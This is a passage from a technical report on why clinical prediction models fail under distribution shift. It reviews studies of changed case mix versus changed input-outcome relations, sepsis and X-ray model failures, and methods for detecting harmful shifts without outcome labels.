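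Other evidence is mixed. NEJM Journal Watch reports a trial that randomized 74 hospital units to test a different warning system, based on nurses' records. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% with the system and 0.95% without it. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* estimated the effect of alerts at one hospital by comparing patients just above and just below the Epic index's alert threshold, who should be much alike. Alerts led to fewer escalations in care. That study counted calls to the emergency team as escalations, whereas the alerts at RWJBarnabas were meant to work by increasing those calls. A recent overview of reviews, *Efficiency of Early Warning Scores in Adult Emergency Department and Inpatient Populations*, concludes that the evidence that early warning scores benefit patients is limited and inconsistent.

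### Few outcomes and late outcomes

Local testing is hardest for small hospitals, which may need it most. A hospital where 50 patients a year have the outcome would take two years to reach the minimum of 100, and about eight years to reach the 408 in the COVID-19 example. By then the early data might be out of date. For example, EuroSCORE's observed-to-expected ratio fell from 0.73 to 0.37 in ten years. Small hospitals can pool their data, but a pooled result may hide the local differences they want to find.

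Outcomes also take time to observe. In Kopanitsa's study, staff learned within three days whether a patient had gone to intensive care, but confirming a diagnosis took two to eight weeks. For a model that predicts death within five years, even a perfect monitoring system would detect some errors years late. Signals that do not depend on outcomes can be available sooner, though they are less direct.

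### When a model changes the outcomes

The most troublesome problem arises when acting on a model's predictions prevents the outcome it predicts. Suppose 1,000 patients each have a 30% risk of death without extra treatment, and the model predicts this correctly. The hospital gives extra treatment to everyone with a predicted risk above 25%, which prevents a third of the deaths.

| | Predicted risk | Extra treatment | Deaths |
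|---|---|---|---|
| Before the hospital uses the model | 30% | No | 300 |
| While the hospital uses it | 30% | Yes | 200 |
| After recalibration | 20% | No | 300 |

In the second period, the model seems to overestimate risk, since 200 patients die instead of 300. An analyst who recalibrates it lowers the prediction to 20%. The patients are now below the threshold, so they get no extra treatment and 300 die again. The next recalibration would raise the prediction back to 30%.

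Treatment also lowers the model's measured ranking performance. Suppose another 1,000 patients have a 5% risk and receive no treatment. The AUROC across both groups was 0.72 before treatment began and is 0.67 with treatment, although the model identifies the people who need help just as well as before.

The analyst confused two risks, 30% without the treatment and 20% with it. Doctors deciding whom to treat need to know the risk without treatment, but the hospital's records contain only the risk with it. A hospital could measure the untreated risk by withholding alerts for a random tenth of the patients. In this example, that would estimate the risk with a standard error of 4.6 percentage points, but ten more patients would be expected to die. Few hospitals would accept that once they believed the treatment worked. They could instead record who got the treatment and adjust for it, which requires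 knowing why doctors treated some patients and not others.

This effect makes post-deployment studies harder to interpret. In Kopanitsa's study, the two systems that prompted staff to act on high scores had the largest calibration losses, which is consistent with staff preventing outcomes. But the outcome rate for the ward system stayed between 8.7% and 9.1%, so prevention alone is unlikely to explain why its predictions became too high. In addition, the outcome was transfer to intensive care, which a high score might make more likely.

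### Planned updates under US rules

In the United States, a company that changes the software in a medical device may have to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again. Congress added an exception to the U.S. Code in December 2022. A company can submit a plan for future updates along with its device, and if FDA authorizes the plan, the company can make those updates without a new application. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is FDA's current guidance on using this exception for AI.

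*FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that the plan must list the specific changes, describe how the company will develop and test each one, and assess the benefits and risks, including bias. It must also specify what would trigger retraining and when the company would return to the earlier version. Updates can be automatic or manual, and can apply everywhere or only at one site. A plan could therefore allow a company to change the intercept separately for each hospital, if the plan specified the data and tests in advance.

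The update must stay within the device's intended use, and the company must follow the plan exactly. For instance, a plan could cover retraining a patient monitor to give fewer false alarms, but not training it to predict something new. If an unforeseen shift calls for a change the plan doesn't cover, the company would usually have to submit a new application.

Some risk models may not need FDA approval. In January 2026 the agency relaxed its guidance on software that supports doctors' decisions. According to Mondaq's *FDA Loosens The Reins*, the earlier version ruled out an exemption for software that produces a risk score, but the new one gives an example of such software for which FDA does not intend to enforce its requirements. Where that policy applies, hospitals and vendors will have to decide for themselves when to test and update a model.

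## Does the mix of cases change, or the relation between inputs and outcome?

A hospital whose model is failing has to work out what changed before choosing a remedy. If only the mix of patients has changed, the old records still show how inputs relate to outcomes, and the hospital can retrain the model with more weight on the kinds of patient it now sees. If the relation has changed, weighting by inputs cannot help, because the old records for each kind of patient reflect the old relation. That is why weighting by age corrected sample A, which had too many older people, but not sample B, which had too many ill people.

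The first view is therefore most useful if the mix of cases usually changes. If the relation between inputs and outcome usually changes, the case is stronger for local testing and updating, or for robust training that allows for unexplained selection. The third view is useful only if some relations change and others hold, because discarding inputs would bring no benefit if every relation held.

### Dividing up a drop in performance

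Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, divide a model's loss of performance into three parts. An analyst can compare the relation in two populations only for kinds of case that occur in both. They therefore construct an artificial "shared" mix, in which a kind of case is common only if it is common in both places. If p(x) and q(x) are the shares of cases with inputs x in the source and the target, the share in the shared mix is proportional to

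p(x) × q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

The invented example below has age as the only input, and the source has no patients aged 80 or over.

| | Under 50 | 50 to 79 | 80 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source mix | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Target mix | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Shared mix | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Model's error rate in the source | 10% | 20% | unknown |
| Model's error rate in the target | 12% | 26% | 40% |

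The average error is 14% in the source and 26% in the target. The method gets from one to the other in three steps:

1. Keep the source's error rates but switch to the shared mix. The average rises from 14% to 15%, so one point comes from familiar but harder cases becoming more common.
2. Keep the shared mix but switch to the target's error rates. The average rises from 15% to 19%, so four points come from a changed relation.
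3. Keep the target's error rates but switch to the target's mix. The average rises from 19% to 26%, so seven points come from cases that were rare or absent in training.

When there are many inputs, the analyst trains a classifier to predict which population a record came from. The analyst then weights each source record by the estimated probability that it came from the target, and each target record by the estimated probability that it came from the source. In the example, with samples of equal size, the source weights are one third for the young and one half for the middle group, which changes the 60:40 mix to 50:50. The method needs outcomes from the target, but fewer than training a new model there would require.

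Cai and colleagues tried the method on census data. They trained a model in West Virginia to predict who had a job, deliberately leaving out education. It was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. Using the method, they attributed a substantial part of the loss to a change in the relation between inputs and outcome. Adding education as an input raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%, without any training data from Maryland.

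In two other tests, the researchers selected people by age. A model trained only on people aged 25 or under was 66% accurate in the general population, and most of the loss in accuracy came from unfamiliar cases. Training on new data from all ages raised accuracy to 73%. When the training data covered all ages but had too many young people, accuracy was 69% and more of the loss came from familiar cases. Reweighting then raised accuracy to 80%, a surprisingly large gain for a method as flexible as a random forest. The researchers had built the shifts in all three tests themselves and knew the right remedy, so the tests are demonstrations.

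A fourth test used satellite images, on which DANN, one of the invariance methods, had done no better than ordinary training. DANN had reduced the drop in performance caused by changed features, as intended, but had increased the drop caused by a changed relation between its features and the outcome.

### What the three parts leave open

The first part cannot always be repaired. If 20% is the lowest error rate any model could achieve for patients aged 50 to 79, reweighting will not reduce it. The third part is ambiguous, because the 40% error rate among the oldest patients has several possible explanations. The training data may have included no such patients, the relation between inputs and outcome may be different in the target population, or these patients' outcomes may be harder to predict in any population.

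The second part also includes label shift, which the method counts as a changed relation. Adjusting the predicted odds would correct for label shift, so the old records would still be useful.

Finally, the method measures how much a chosen score worsens, so it can miss a large change. A model trained on sample B would classify nobody as ill, because even older people in that sample have a risk of only 30.8%. Its error rate would be 20.3% in the sample and 6% in the town. The method would show an improvement, although the risks the model predicts are about three to four times too high for the town.

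### Moves between states and cities

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied the method to real moves between places and years. They used three US census datasets to predict whether a person earned over $50,000, had moved house or had public health insurance, and two traffic datasets to predict whether a road accident was severe and whether a taxi ride would take over half an hour. They compared 22 training methods, each with 200 settings. The table shows the seven moves they examined most closely. Its last column gives the proportion of the variation in target accuracy across all methods and settings that source accuracy explains.

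| | Accuracy lost (points) | Share of loss from a changed relation | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 19% |
| Moving house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 37% |
| Taxi rides, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 51% |
| Insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 38% |
| Accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 4% |
| Insurance, New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 75% |
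| Income, younger to older people | 11.2 | 0% | 84% |

Liu and colleagues created the last row artificially, by sampling Californians by age, because changes in the mix dominated so few of the natural moves. Source accuracy was a good guide to target accuracy only in the last two rows, where the mix mattered most. The fourth view's advice to choose the model with the best source accuracy is therefore less reliable when the relation changes. But the pattern is loose, since source accuracy was a middling guide for the taxi data, which had the largest share of loss from a changed relation.

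Among moves where accuracy fell by more than eight points, the paper attributes most of the loss to a changed relation between inputs and outcome in 80% of cases (in its introduction) or 87.2% (in its main analysis). The exact percentage is uncertain because the paper gives the number of such moves as 169, which appears to be the number of all the natural moves in the study, including the one in New York where accuracy fell by only 6.4 points. By either figure, a changed relation is the usual cause of large failures in these data, but neither figure measures how often large failures happen.

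Liu and colleagues suspect that missing inputs are responsible, and they tested this idea on Puerto Rico. The relation between inputs and income differed most there for graduates in jobs such as management and teaching, which suggested to them that language mattered. When they added each person's proficiency in English as an input, the loss of accuracy fell from 10.3 points to 2.1. Adding it made no significant difference when they moved the model from California to South Dakota.

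This does not prove that English affects incomes in Puerto Rico as it does in California. Most people in Puerto Rico mainly speak Spanish, so a model that has learned to predict lower incomes for people with poor English will predict lower incomes for Puerto Ricans in general. If that is what helped, simply adjusting for the smaller share of people with high incomes might have worked nearly as well. Liu and colleagues did not report that comparison.

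They also tested adding a small amount of local data. Accuracy improved more with 250 people from the part of the population where the relation between inputs and outcome seemed to differ most than with 250 people chosen at random. But finding that part of the population already required labeled data from Puerto Rico.

The relation between inputs and outcome seems to differ more between places than between groups of people in the same place. On five datasets common in fairness research, Liu and colleagues trained a model on the largest demographic group, such as white men, and applied it to the smallest, such as non-white women. The model made only slightly more errors than one trained on the smaller group, so the relation must have been similar in both groups.

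None of the special training methods worked reliably. Combinations of decision trees had competitive target accuracy on six of the seven moves, but mainly because they started with higher accuracy. They lost about as much as other methods did. The results of robust training depended heavily on its settings. Liu, Wang and colleagues revised the paper in 2024 as *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, testing 60,000 combinations of methods and settings. They again found that changes in the relation between inputs and outcome were the most common kind of shift and that robust methods did no better than ordinary ones. For robust training, the type of underlying model and its settings mattered more than the size or shape of the set of populations the training was designed to cover.

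### A benchmark that seems to disagree

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, reached a different conclusion about causes. They assembled 15 tasks from health, education, finance and public policy, and tested 19 methods on them, tuning each 100 times per task. They included a task only if a well-tuned ordinary model did significantly worse on the target population, so TableShift can't be used to estimate how often models fail either.

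The losses in accuracy ranged from 1.25 points, for predicting income in a new region, to 34.5 points, for predicting whether students at new schools would answer a question correctly. Accuracy fell by 6.3 points when a model that predicts death in intensive care was applied to patients with a different type of insurance, and by 4.5 points when a diabetes model was applied to different racial groups. No method eliminated the losses. Methods designed for robustness tended to lose less, but only because they were less accurate on the source data.

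The size of the gap correlated at 0.71 with the change in how common the outcome was. Gardner and colleagues found no clear link between the gap and their measure of change in the relation between inputs and outcome, and they tentatively suggest that changes in the inputs explain most of the rest of the gap. Their evidence is a correlation of 0.99 between changes in the inputs and changes in the models' predictions. But a trained model's predictions depend only on its inputs, so this correlation would be high whether or not the relation had also changed.

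The link with the frequency of the outcome doesn't show whether the mix of cases or the relation changed, either. An outcome can become more common because there are more high-risk people or because people with the same inputs are at higher risk. Accuracy also changes with frequency, whatever the cause. A model that predicts survival for everyone loses six percentage points of accuracy if the death rate rises from 5% to 11%. Some of what Gardner and colleagues call a change in outcome frequency could therefore be what Liu and colleagues call a changed relation.

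The benchmarks also test different changes of population. Both include census data on income, but performance fell by 1.25 points when Gardner and colleagues trained models on several regions and tested them on another, and by 10.3 points when models trained on California were tested on Puerto Rico. Liu and colleagues chose the California and Puerto Rico example because the relation between inputs and outcome changes strongly. Many of TableShift's other tasks divide people by a characteristic such as poverty level or body mass index, which changes the mix of cases by design. How often researchers find a changed relation therefore depends on which populations they choose to compare.

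Models are also often used on data from a later period than their training data. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) contrasts TableShift with a later benchmark, TabReD, whose developers argue that all tabular data change over time and that researchers should test on later records than they train on. In the one comparison over time in the table above, most of the loss came from a change in the mix of cases, but one example from one state is not enough to show that this is typical.

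### The Epic Sepsis Model

The way hospitals collect data can change the relation between recorded inputs and recorded outcomes even if the illness is the same, and neither benchmark has much to do with this. Such a change may partly explain the best-known failure of a hospital model. The Epic Sepsis Model warns staff about patients who may be developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and Cai and colleagues note that hundreds of US hospitals have used it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. The AUROC was 0.63, whereas the developer's figures are usually quoted as 0.76 to 0.83. At the alert threshold they studied, the model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, although it flagged 18% of all stays.

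The timing of the predictions, rather than a large distribution shift, explains much of the difference. Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the onset of sepsis. When they included scores from the three hours after onset, the AUROC rose to 0.80. By then, doctors may have ordered tests or treatment, and the model could use those orders as inputs. If the developer's figures also included late scores, the model may have performed no worse in Michigan than elsewhere, and the figures may have overstated its usefulness everywhere.

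The mix of patients probably matters too. *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Lyons, Hofford and colleagues, 2023) compared the model's performance across nine hospitals in one network. The model did worse at hospitals where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several other illnesses. A change in the mix could explain this, because people who are already very ill have abnormal test results with or without sepsis, which makes it harder to tell who has it. But nine hospitals are too few to separate these factors, and the relation between inputs and outcome may also have differed between hospitals.

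### Hospital markers in X-rays

Liu and colleagues expect the relation between inputs and outcome to change less often in images than in tables, because an image usually contains most of what a person needs to label it. The relation can still change, as work on X-ray models shows. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, combined images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34% showed pneumonia, with images from the US National Institutes of Health, where about 1% did. A network could identify an image's source almost every time, partly from metal markers that technicians place beside the patient.

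Ranking images for pneumonia by source alone, with every Mount Sinai image above every image from the other source, gave an AUROC of 0.86. A network trained on the combined images scored 0.93 on held-out images from the same two sources, but 0.82 at a third hospital.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) found a more extreme case in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Researchers had often taken images of COVID-19 patients from one collection and images of other people from another. A model could then identify the COVID-19 patients from any difference between the collections, such as text printed on the image or the position of the shoulders. The AUROC fell from above 0.99 on held-out images to below 0.8 on images from other sources. Comparing older men who have a disease with healthy university students creates the same problem, because the groups also differ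 in age.

Whether the mix of cases or the relation between inputs and outcome has changed depends on how an analyst describes the inputs. If the inputs are pixels, an image from a third hospital is a new kind of case, because no training image had that hospital's markers. If they are the features that the network uses, the relation has changed, because the markers no longer predict disease. An analyst can apply Cai and colleagues' method to either the raw inputs or a network's features. Reweighting would be a poor remedy under either description. More data would help if each hospital contributed ill and healthy patients in similar proportions, so that the markers did not predict disease.

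### From clinical trials to other patients

Banerjee, de Sisternes and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction of age-related macular degeneration disease using a sequential deep learning approach*, trained a model on data from a clinical trial and tested it at an ordinary clinic in Miami. The model uses a series of eye scans to predict when the "dry" form of the disease will turn into the "wet" form, which can quickly destroy sight. Its AUROC fell from 0.96 in the trial to 0.82 at the clinic for predictions over the next 3 months, and from 0.97 to 0.68 for predictions over the next 21 months.

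Everyone in the trial already had the wet form in one eye, which greatly raises the risk to the other, and 22% of the eyes in the trial progressed, compared with 10% in Miami. Trial patients had scans every month, while the Miami patients had one every ten months on average. The Miami data also lacked race and smoking, which were inputs to the model. The mix of cases had therefore changed. The meaning of the inputs had changed too, because a given change between two scans is less alarming over ten months than over one.

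The design of the trial probably inflated the 21-month result. The trial lasted 24 months, and the researchers excluded any scan without a known outcome over the following 21 months. An eye that did not progress could therefore contribute scans only from the first three months, so every later scan they kept came from an eye that progressed. A model that processes a patient's visits in order could learn that a long history means progression, which would be true in the trial but would not help it in Miami. This selection on the outcome would explain why predictions over 21 months seemed slightly easier than predictions over 3 months in the trial, and why the 21-month predictions got so much worse outside it.

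In *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (2024), Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues used data from several trials to try to predict which patients with schizophrenia would improve on antipsychotic drugs. Their models were accurate for held-out patients from the same trial but no better than chance in other trials. Training on all the trials but one did not improve predictions for the one left out. If only the mix of patients had differed, pooling the trials should have helped by covering more kinds of patient. The failure therefore suggests that the relation between patients' characteristics and their outcomes changed, perhaps because treatment or symptom ratings differed between trials. Small samples could also have contributed, so the evidence is not conclusive.

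### Appendicitis in two German hospitals

*External validation of predictive models for diagnosis, management and severity* (Marcinkevičs, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) found that local data cannot always restore performance. The study applied models trained on 430 children with suspected appendicitis in Regensburg to 301 children in Düsseldorf. The table gives the AUROC of the study's random forest for three outcomes.

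| | Regensburg | Düsseldorf | Düsseldorf, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appendicitis | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Surgery | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Complications | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Retraining used data from all the Regensburg patients and 80% of the Düsseldorf patients. The retrained model was tested on only about 60 children, so small gains or losses mean little, but its performance clearly did not return to 0.96.

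Much of the performance lost in Düsseldorf may never have been achievable there. Ultrasound showed the appendix in 24% of the children there, compared with 65% in Regensburg, so the inputs contained less information. The outcomes also differed. Surgeons operated on 81% of the children in Düsseldorf and 38% in Regensburg, so a model trained to predict surgery was partly learning how one hospital decides when to operate.

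How appendicitis was diagnosed depended on whether the child had an operation. After an operation, doctors could examine the appendix under a microscope. For children who had no operation, the researchers recorded appendicitis if the appendix was at least 6 mm wide and a standard symptom score was at least 4. Both measurements were inputs to the model. If the Regensburg data followed the same rule, the model could reproduce the diagnosis from these two inputs alone for up to 62% of the children there, but for only about 20% in Düsseldorf. The relation between the inputs and the recorded diagnosis would then have changed even if the disease was the same in both cities.

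### Kidney injury and antibiotic resistance

It is hard to tell from a drop in AUROC alone what caused it. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 47 studies of intensive care patients, of which only 14 tested a model on outside data. The review reports that AUROC often fell by nearly 0.05 to 0.1, but individual results vary much more, from a loss of 0.13 to a gain of 0.17. Some of these differences may have arisen only because the new patients were easier or harder to rank, and the review does not separate this effect from changes in the relation between inputs and outcome.

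Bacteria allow a cleaner comparison, because a genome contains most of what determines whether a drug will work. Hicks, Wheeler and colleagues (*Evaluation of parameters affecting performance and reliability*, 2019) predicted antibiotic resistance in seven collections of gonorrhea samples. Some collections came from one city and others from many countries, and some deliberately included extra resistant strains. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of resistant samples and the share of non-resistant samples that a model classifies correctly.

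For ciprofloxacin, balanced accuracy was at least 93% in every collection. A single mutation accounts for nearly all resistance to this drug, so the relation was simple and the same everywhere. For azithromycin, to which bacteria become resistant in many ways, balanced accuracy ranged from 57% to 94%. With one exception, models trained on six collections did significantly worse on the seventh than models trained on part of the seventh. Adding the other six collections to the local data significantly helped in two cases and hurt in one.

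The biology of azithromycin resistance presumably did not vary by country, but how common each resistance mechanism was did, so in principle this was a change in the mix of cases. But a model that has not identified the mechanisms may rely on other genes that happen to be common in resistant strains from one place, and those associations can change. The researchers also matched two of the collections for size and for the distribution of resistance levels, and models for the two still differed in accuracy, so correcting the frequency of resistance was not enough to remove the difference.

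### Aligning the inputs in a sepsis study

If a change in the mix of cases were the main problem in hospitals, making the inputs more alike should help. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A machine learning model for in-hospital mortality prediction*, tried a version of this for patients with sepsis and heart injury. They trained a random forest on 1,226 patients from a Boston hospital and tested it on 962 patients from an older database at the same hospital (AUROC 0.82) and on 280 patients from Nanjing, China (AUROC 0.76).

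The researchers then sorted the values of the most shifted inputs into bands taken from the training data. This made the inputs look more alike, but AUROC fell by 0.003 to 0.023. The predicted probabilities improved, and their average squared error in Nanjing fell by up to 0.035. Removing a setting that had given deaths extra weight during training cut the same error by more, 0.041, so some of the apparent shift came from how they had trained the model. Banding values is also much cruder than reweighting patients, so the experiment is only weak evidence against the first view.

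The Nanjing patients had a median organ failure score of 8, compared with 4 in the training data, and were seven years older on average. Yet 24% of them died, compared with 35% in the training data. If the relation between these inputs and death had been the same in both groups, the older and sicker Nanjing patients should have had a higher death rate. Differences in the other inputs could explain some of the lower death rate, but probably not all of it.

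The older Boston data suggest that the three groups may have differed less in how ill they were than in how the researchers calculated the score or selected patients. The median score in those data was 7, at the same hospital and for the same condition, and 29% of the patients died. Wang and colleagues identified heart injury with different blood tests in each group. To exclude other causes, they used diagnosis codes in Boston but reviewed the records by hand in Nanjing.

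### What data would settle the question

Telling whether the mix of cases or the relation between inputs and outcome has changed for a particular use requires outcomes and the model's inputs for a random sample of the target population. Inputs alone can show that the mix has changed, but not whether the relation has. The hospital should first check that both places define the outcome the same way and record it at the same point in the patient's care. Without that check, the results of the sepsis, eye and appendicitis studies could all be mistaken for changes in disease or patients.

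The sample has to be fairly large. Suppose the hospital in the invented example collects outcomes for 500 patients and has plentiful source data. About 350 of the patients will be under 80 and have counterparts in the source. The estimated four-point loss from a changed relation would have a standard error of about two points, so its 95% confidence interval would run from roughly zero to eight. With 2,000 patients, the interval would run from about two to six.

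If the relation has changed, the hospital can compare the inputs of ill patients in the two places, and then those of well patients. If each group has similar inputs in both places, label shift is a reasonable explanation and the hospital can adjust the predicted odds. Otherwise, it can measure a suspected missing variable in both places and see whether the difference disappears when the model includes it, as happened with education in Maryland. The hospital can also train a model on local patients alone. If that model does no better than the imported one, the loss in performance may come from harder cases or poorer inputs.

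No amount of target data can show whether the relation has changed for the patients over 80, because the source data contain no comparable patients. Whether or not it has changed, the hospital would need to collect outcomes for them.

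## Can failure be foreseen before outcomes are known?

To find out why a model is failing, a hospital needs outcomes for its own patients, which can take weeks or years to arrive. The model's inputs are available immediately, so researchers have tried to predict failure from them, or from the training data alone. No such method can work for every kind of shift, as the example of a hypothetical clinic over two years shows.

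| | Under 50 | Over 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Last year | 500 patients, 2% ill | 500 patients, 10% ill |
| This year | 500 patients, 2% ill | 500 patients, 20% ill |

A model trained on last year's records may give older patients half their true risk this year, even if patients' ages are the same in both years. Anything computed from the ages alone would also be the same, including the model's predictions, its confidence and how often it agrees with other models, so none of these could reveal the error. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) reports a test of concept shift alone, where the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes but the inputs don't. Every warning signal showed exactly zero change. This was inevitable because each signal was computed only from the inputs.

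Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved more generally, in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, that even with perfect knowledge of the source distribution and of the target's inputs, nobody can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in the target unless some assumption determines P(Y | X) there. In the example of the two hypothetical towns, the same data fit both, but a classifier that labels everyone healthy is wrong for 6% of people in one and 19.2% in the other.

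### Auditing the training data

A developer can check a dataset for possible causes of failure before training a model on it. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) introduces G-AUDIT, which searches for recorded attributes that a model could misuse, such as the hospital or the camera. It scores each attribute on utility, which is how much knowing the attribute reduces uncertainty about the outcome, and detectability, which is how well a model can recover the attribute from the inputs. An attribute that scores high on both is a possible shortcut.

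Detectability must be measured carefully when the disease affects the inputs. If most cancer images came from one clinic, a network could guess the clinic just by recognizing cancer. In such cases, Drenkow and colleagues train one network on images with the disease and another on images without it, so that recognizing the disease no longer helps with the guess.

They audited 25,331 images of skin lesions, some malignant and some benign. The table gives five of the attributes.

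| | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Patient's sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin color | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The researchers had resized all the images to the same dimensions, but a network could still recover the original height, probably by recognizing the camera or the clinic. Even with a utility of only 0.05, a yes-or-no marker matches the outcome about 63% of the time if two outcomes are equally common.

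To estimate how much harm such a cue could do, Drenkow and colleagues planted an obvious artificial marker in the data, trained a model, and reversed the marker's relation to the outcome in the test set. When the marker's utility was similar to that of the most suspicious real attributes, AUROC fell by about 0.2. This is a rough upper limit, since real cues are harder to detect and seldom reverse completely. An earlier version of the method, *Data AUDIT* (2023), reliably detected nearly invisible planted cues in a study with hundreds of trained models.

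An audit cannot establish whether a cue is legitimate. In intensive care records, the method rated ventilator use as highly detectable, but ventilators are used for very sick patients, so a model can legitimately use that information to predict death. Drenkow and colleagues accept that experts must make this judgment. The method also covers only recorded attributes and does not test whether some kinds of patients are missing from the data. Skin color had no utility in the lesion data, but a model trained on few images of dark skin could still perform poorly on such images.

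### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Once a model is in use, an analyst can test whether the new inputs differ from the training inputs. With enough data, such tests detect very small differences, many of them harmless, so some researchers try to estimate the model's accuracy on the new inputs instead.

Garg and colleagues estimate accuracy on the target population from the model's confidence. Suppose a model predicts 80% of held-out source cases correctly. The method finds the confidence threshold that 80% of all held-out source cases exceed, say 0.7. If only 65% of target cases exceed 0.7, the estimated accuracy there is 65%. The method assumes that the share of cases above the threshold still matches accuracy after the shift. They proved that it does in a simple theoretical model where a misleading cue becomes less reliable while another input still fully determines the outcome.

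On natural changes to ImageNet photographs, the estimates were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points, compared with 6.0 points for estimates made by averaging the model's confidence. The method did worse when the target data contained new subgroups of familiar classes, as might happen when a hospital admits new kinds of patients. Its average errors on four such tests ranged from 6.6 to 18.3 points, compared with 4.2 to 10.3 when the subgroups were familiar.

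### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) compared the predictions of many neural networks in *Agreement-on-the-Line*. Where target accuracy followed source accuracy along a straight line, the share of target cases on which two networks agreed followed the share of source cases on which they agreed, along nearly the same line. Measuring agreement does not require outcomes, so an analyst can fit the line to agreement and use it to estimate target accuracy from source accuracy.

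For example, if agreement follows a line through the origin with a slope of 0.7 on the probit scale, a network with 92% source accuracy should have about 84% target accuracy.

On eight shifts where accuracy followed a line, average errors ranged from 0.3 to 3.9 points. On the tumor slides from an unfamiliar hospital, where accuracy did not follow a line, the error was 5.5 points, compared with 11.9 for Garg and colleagues' method. An analyst could have seen this problem in advance, because agreement did not follow a line either. The analyst also doesn't need dozens of separate networks, since versions saved during a single training run gave errors of 2.2 and 3.6 points on two image sets.

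However, the two lines matched only for neural networks. For random forests and linear models, which are common in hospitals, the agreement line had a different slope or intercept. The built-in check would also fail in the invented clinic, where agreement would be identical in both years. The points would lie perfectly on a line, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that accuracy had not changed.

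### Alarms for harmful shifts only

A hospital may not need an accuracy estimate if it has an alarm that ignores harmless changes. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues built such an alarm, called D3M (*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, 2025). It draws many slightly different versions of a model's last layer, all consistent with the training data, and finds the one that disagrees most with the original model's predictions on a new batch of patients. D3M raises an alarm if that disagreement is higher than in 95% of batches from the source population. The hospital doesn't have to keep the training data, which helps with privacy.

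*When to Trust a PFN*, by Nguyen and colleagues, adapts the idea to tabular foundation models in a detector called CALD. It briefly retrains part of the model to predict a small set of labeled source cases correctly while changing its earlier predictions on the new batch. These two goals conflict when the new patients resemble the source patients, which keeps the error on the labeled cases high. The error falls when the new patients are very different, because the model can then meet both goals, so CALD raises an alarm when the error is unusually low.

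The researchers tested CALD on 14 shifts and counted seven as harmful because accuracy fell by more than 4.8 points. The table shows averages of the published results for two versions of CALD and three of the 15 simpler methods the researchers compared it with.

| | Harmful shifts: batches flagged | Other shifts: batches not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 57% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 47% |
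| Model's own confidence | 95% | 45% |
| GradOrth, a score based on gradients | 76% | 64% |
| D-MMD, a test for changed inputs | 94% | 17% |

CALD with TabICL best balanced catching harmful shifts against avoiding false alarms, but it was only modestly better than using the model's own confidence. The test for changed inputs caught nearly as many harmful shifts, mainly because it nearly always raised an alarm. On one income dataset where accuracy rose by 9.4 points, the test flagged every batch, while CALD flagged none.

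False alarms are hard to avoid because a shift lowers accuracy only if it moves patients toward the kinds of case that the model gets wrong. Without outcomes, a detector cannot identify those kinds of case, so it also flags shifts toward other kinds. If a hospital had ten harmless shifts for every harmful one, fewer than one alarm in five would indicate a harmful shift at the rates in the first row.

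When there is no shift, CALD is guaranteed to raise a false alarm at most 7% of the time, given 50 calibration batches, an alarm set at the 5% level, and settings that were not tuned on shifted data. The researchers did tune the settings on shifted data for the results above, but fixed settings worked about as well on average. They consider pure label shift and concept shift outside the method's scope.

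### Simulating a crowded emergency department

A stress test on simulated patients can change how the inputs relate to the outcome, because the researchers decide what happens to those patients. Delos Reyes, Capurro and Geard (2026), in *Generating synthetic electronic health record data using agent-based models*, tested three models that predict whether an emergency department visit will last more than four hours. The models make this prediction when the patient arrives, using only information about the patient, such as age, vital signs and main complaint.

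The researchers built a simulated department from the records of a Boston hospital. Its patients came from the test data, and each needed the same sequence of examinations and treatments as in real life. The researchers removed the estimated waiting times from the records, and the simulation generated new ones based on the availability of beds, staff and scanners. Under normal conditions, the median simulated visit lasted 5.81 hours, compared with 5.85 in the real data. The models performed about as well on the simulated visits as on real ones.

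They then simulated four days of a mass casualty incident, with 1,000 runs for each scenario. The table gives the results for the gradient boosting model.

| | Normal | 20% more arrivals | 20% fewer clinicians | Lab tests 20 minutes slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median visit (hours) | 5.8 | 9.1 | 8.7 | 8.4 |
| Visits over four hours | 75% | 87% | 88% | 89% |
| Share of long visits the model predicted | 95% | 91% | 92% | 92% |
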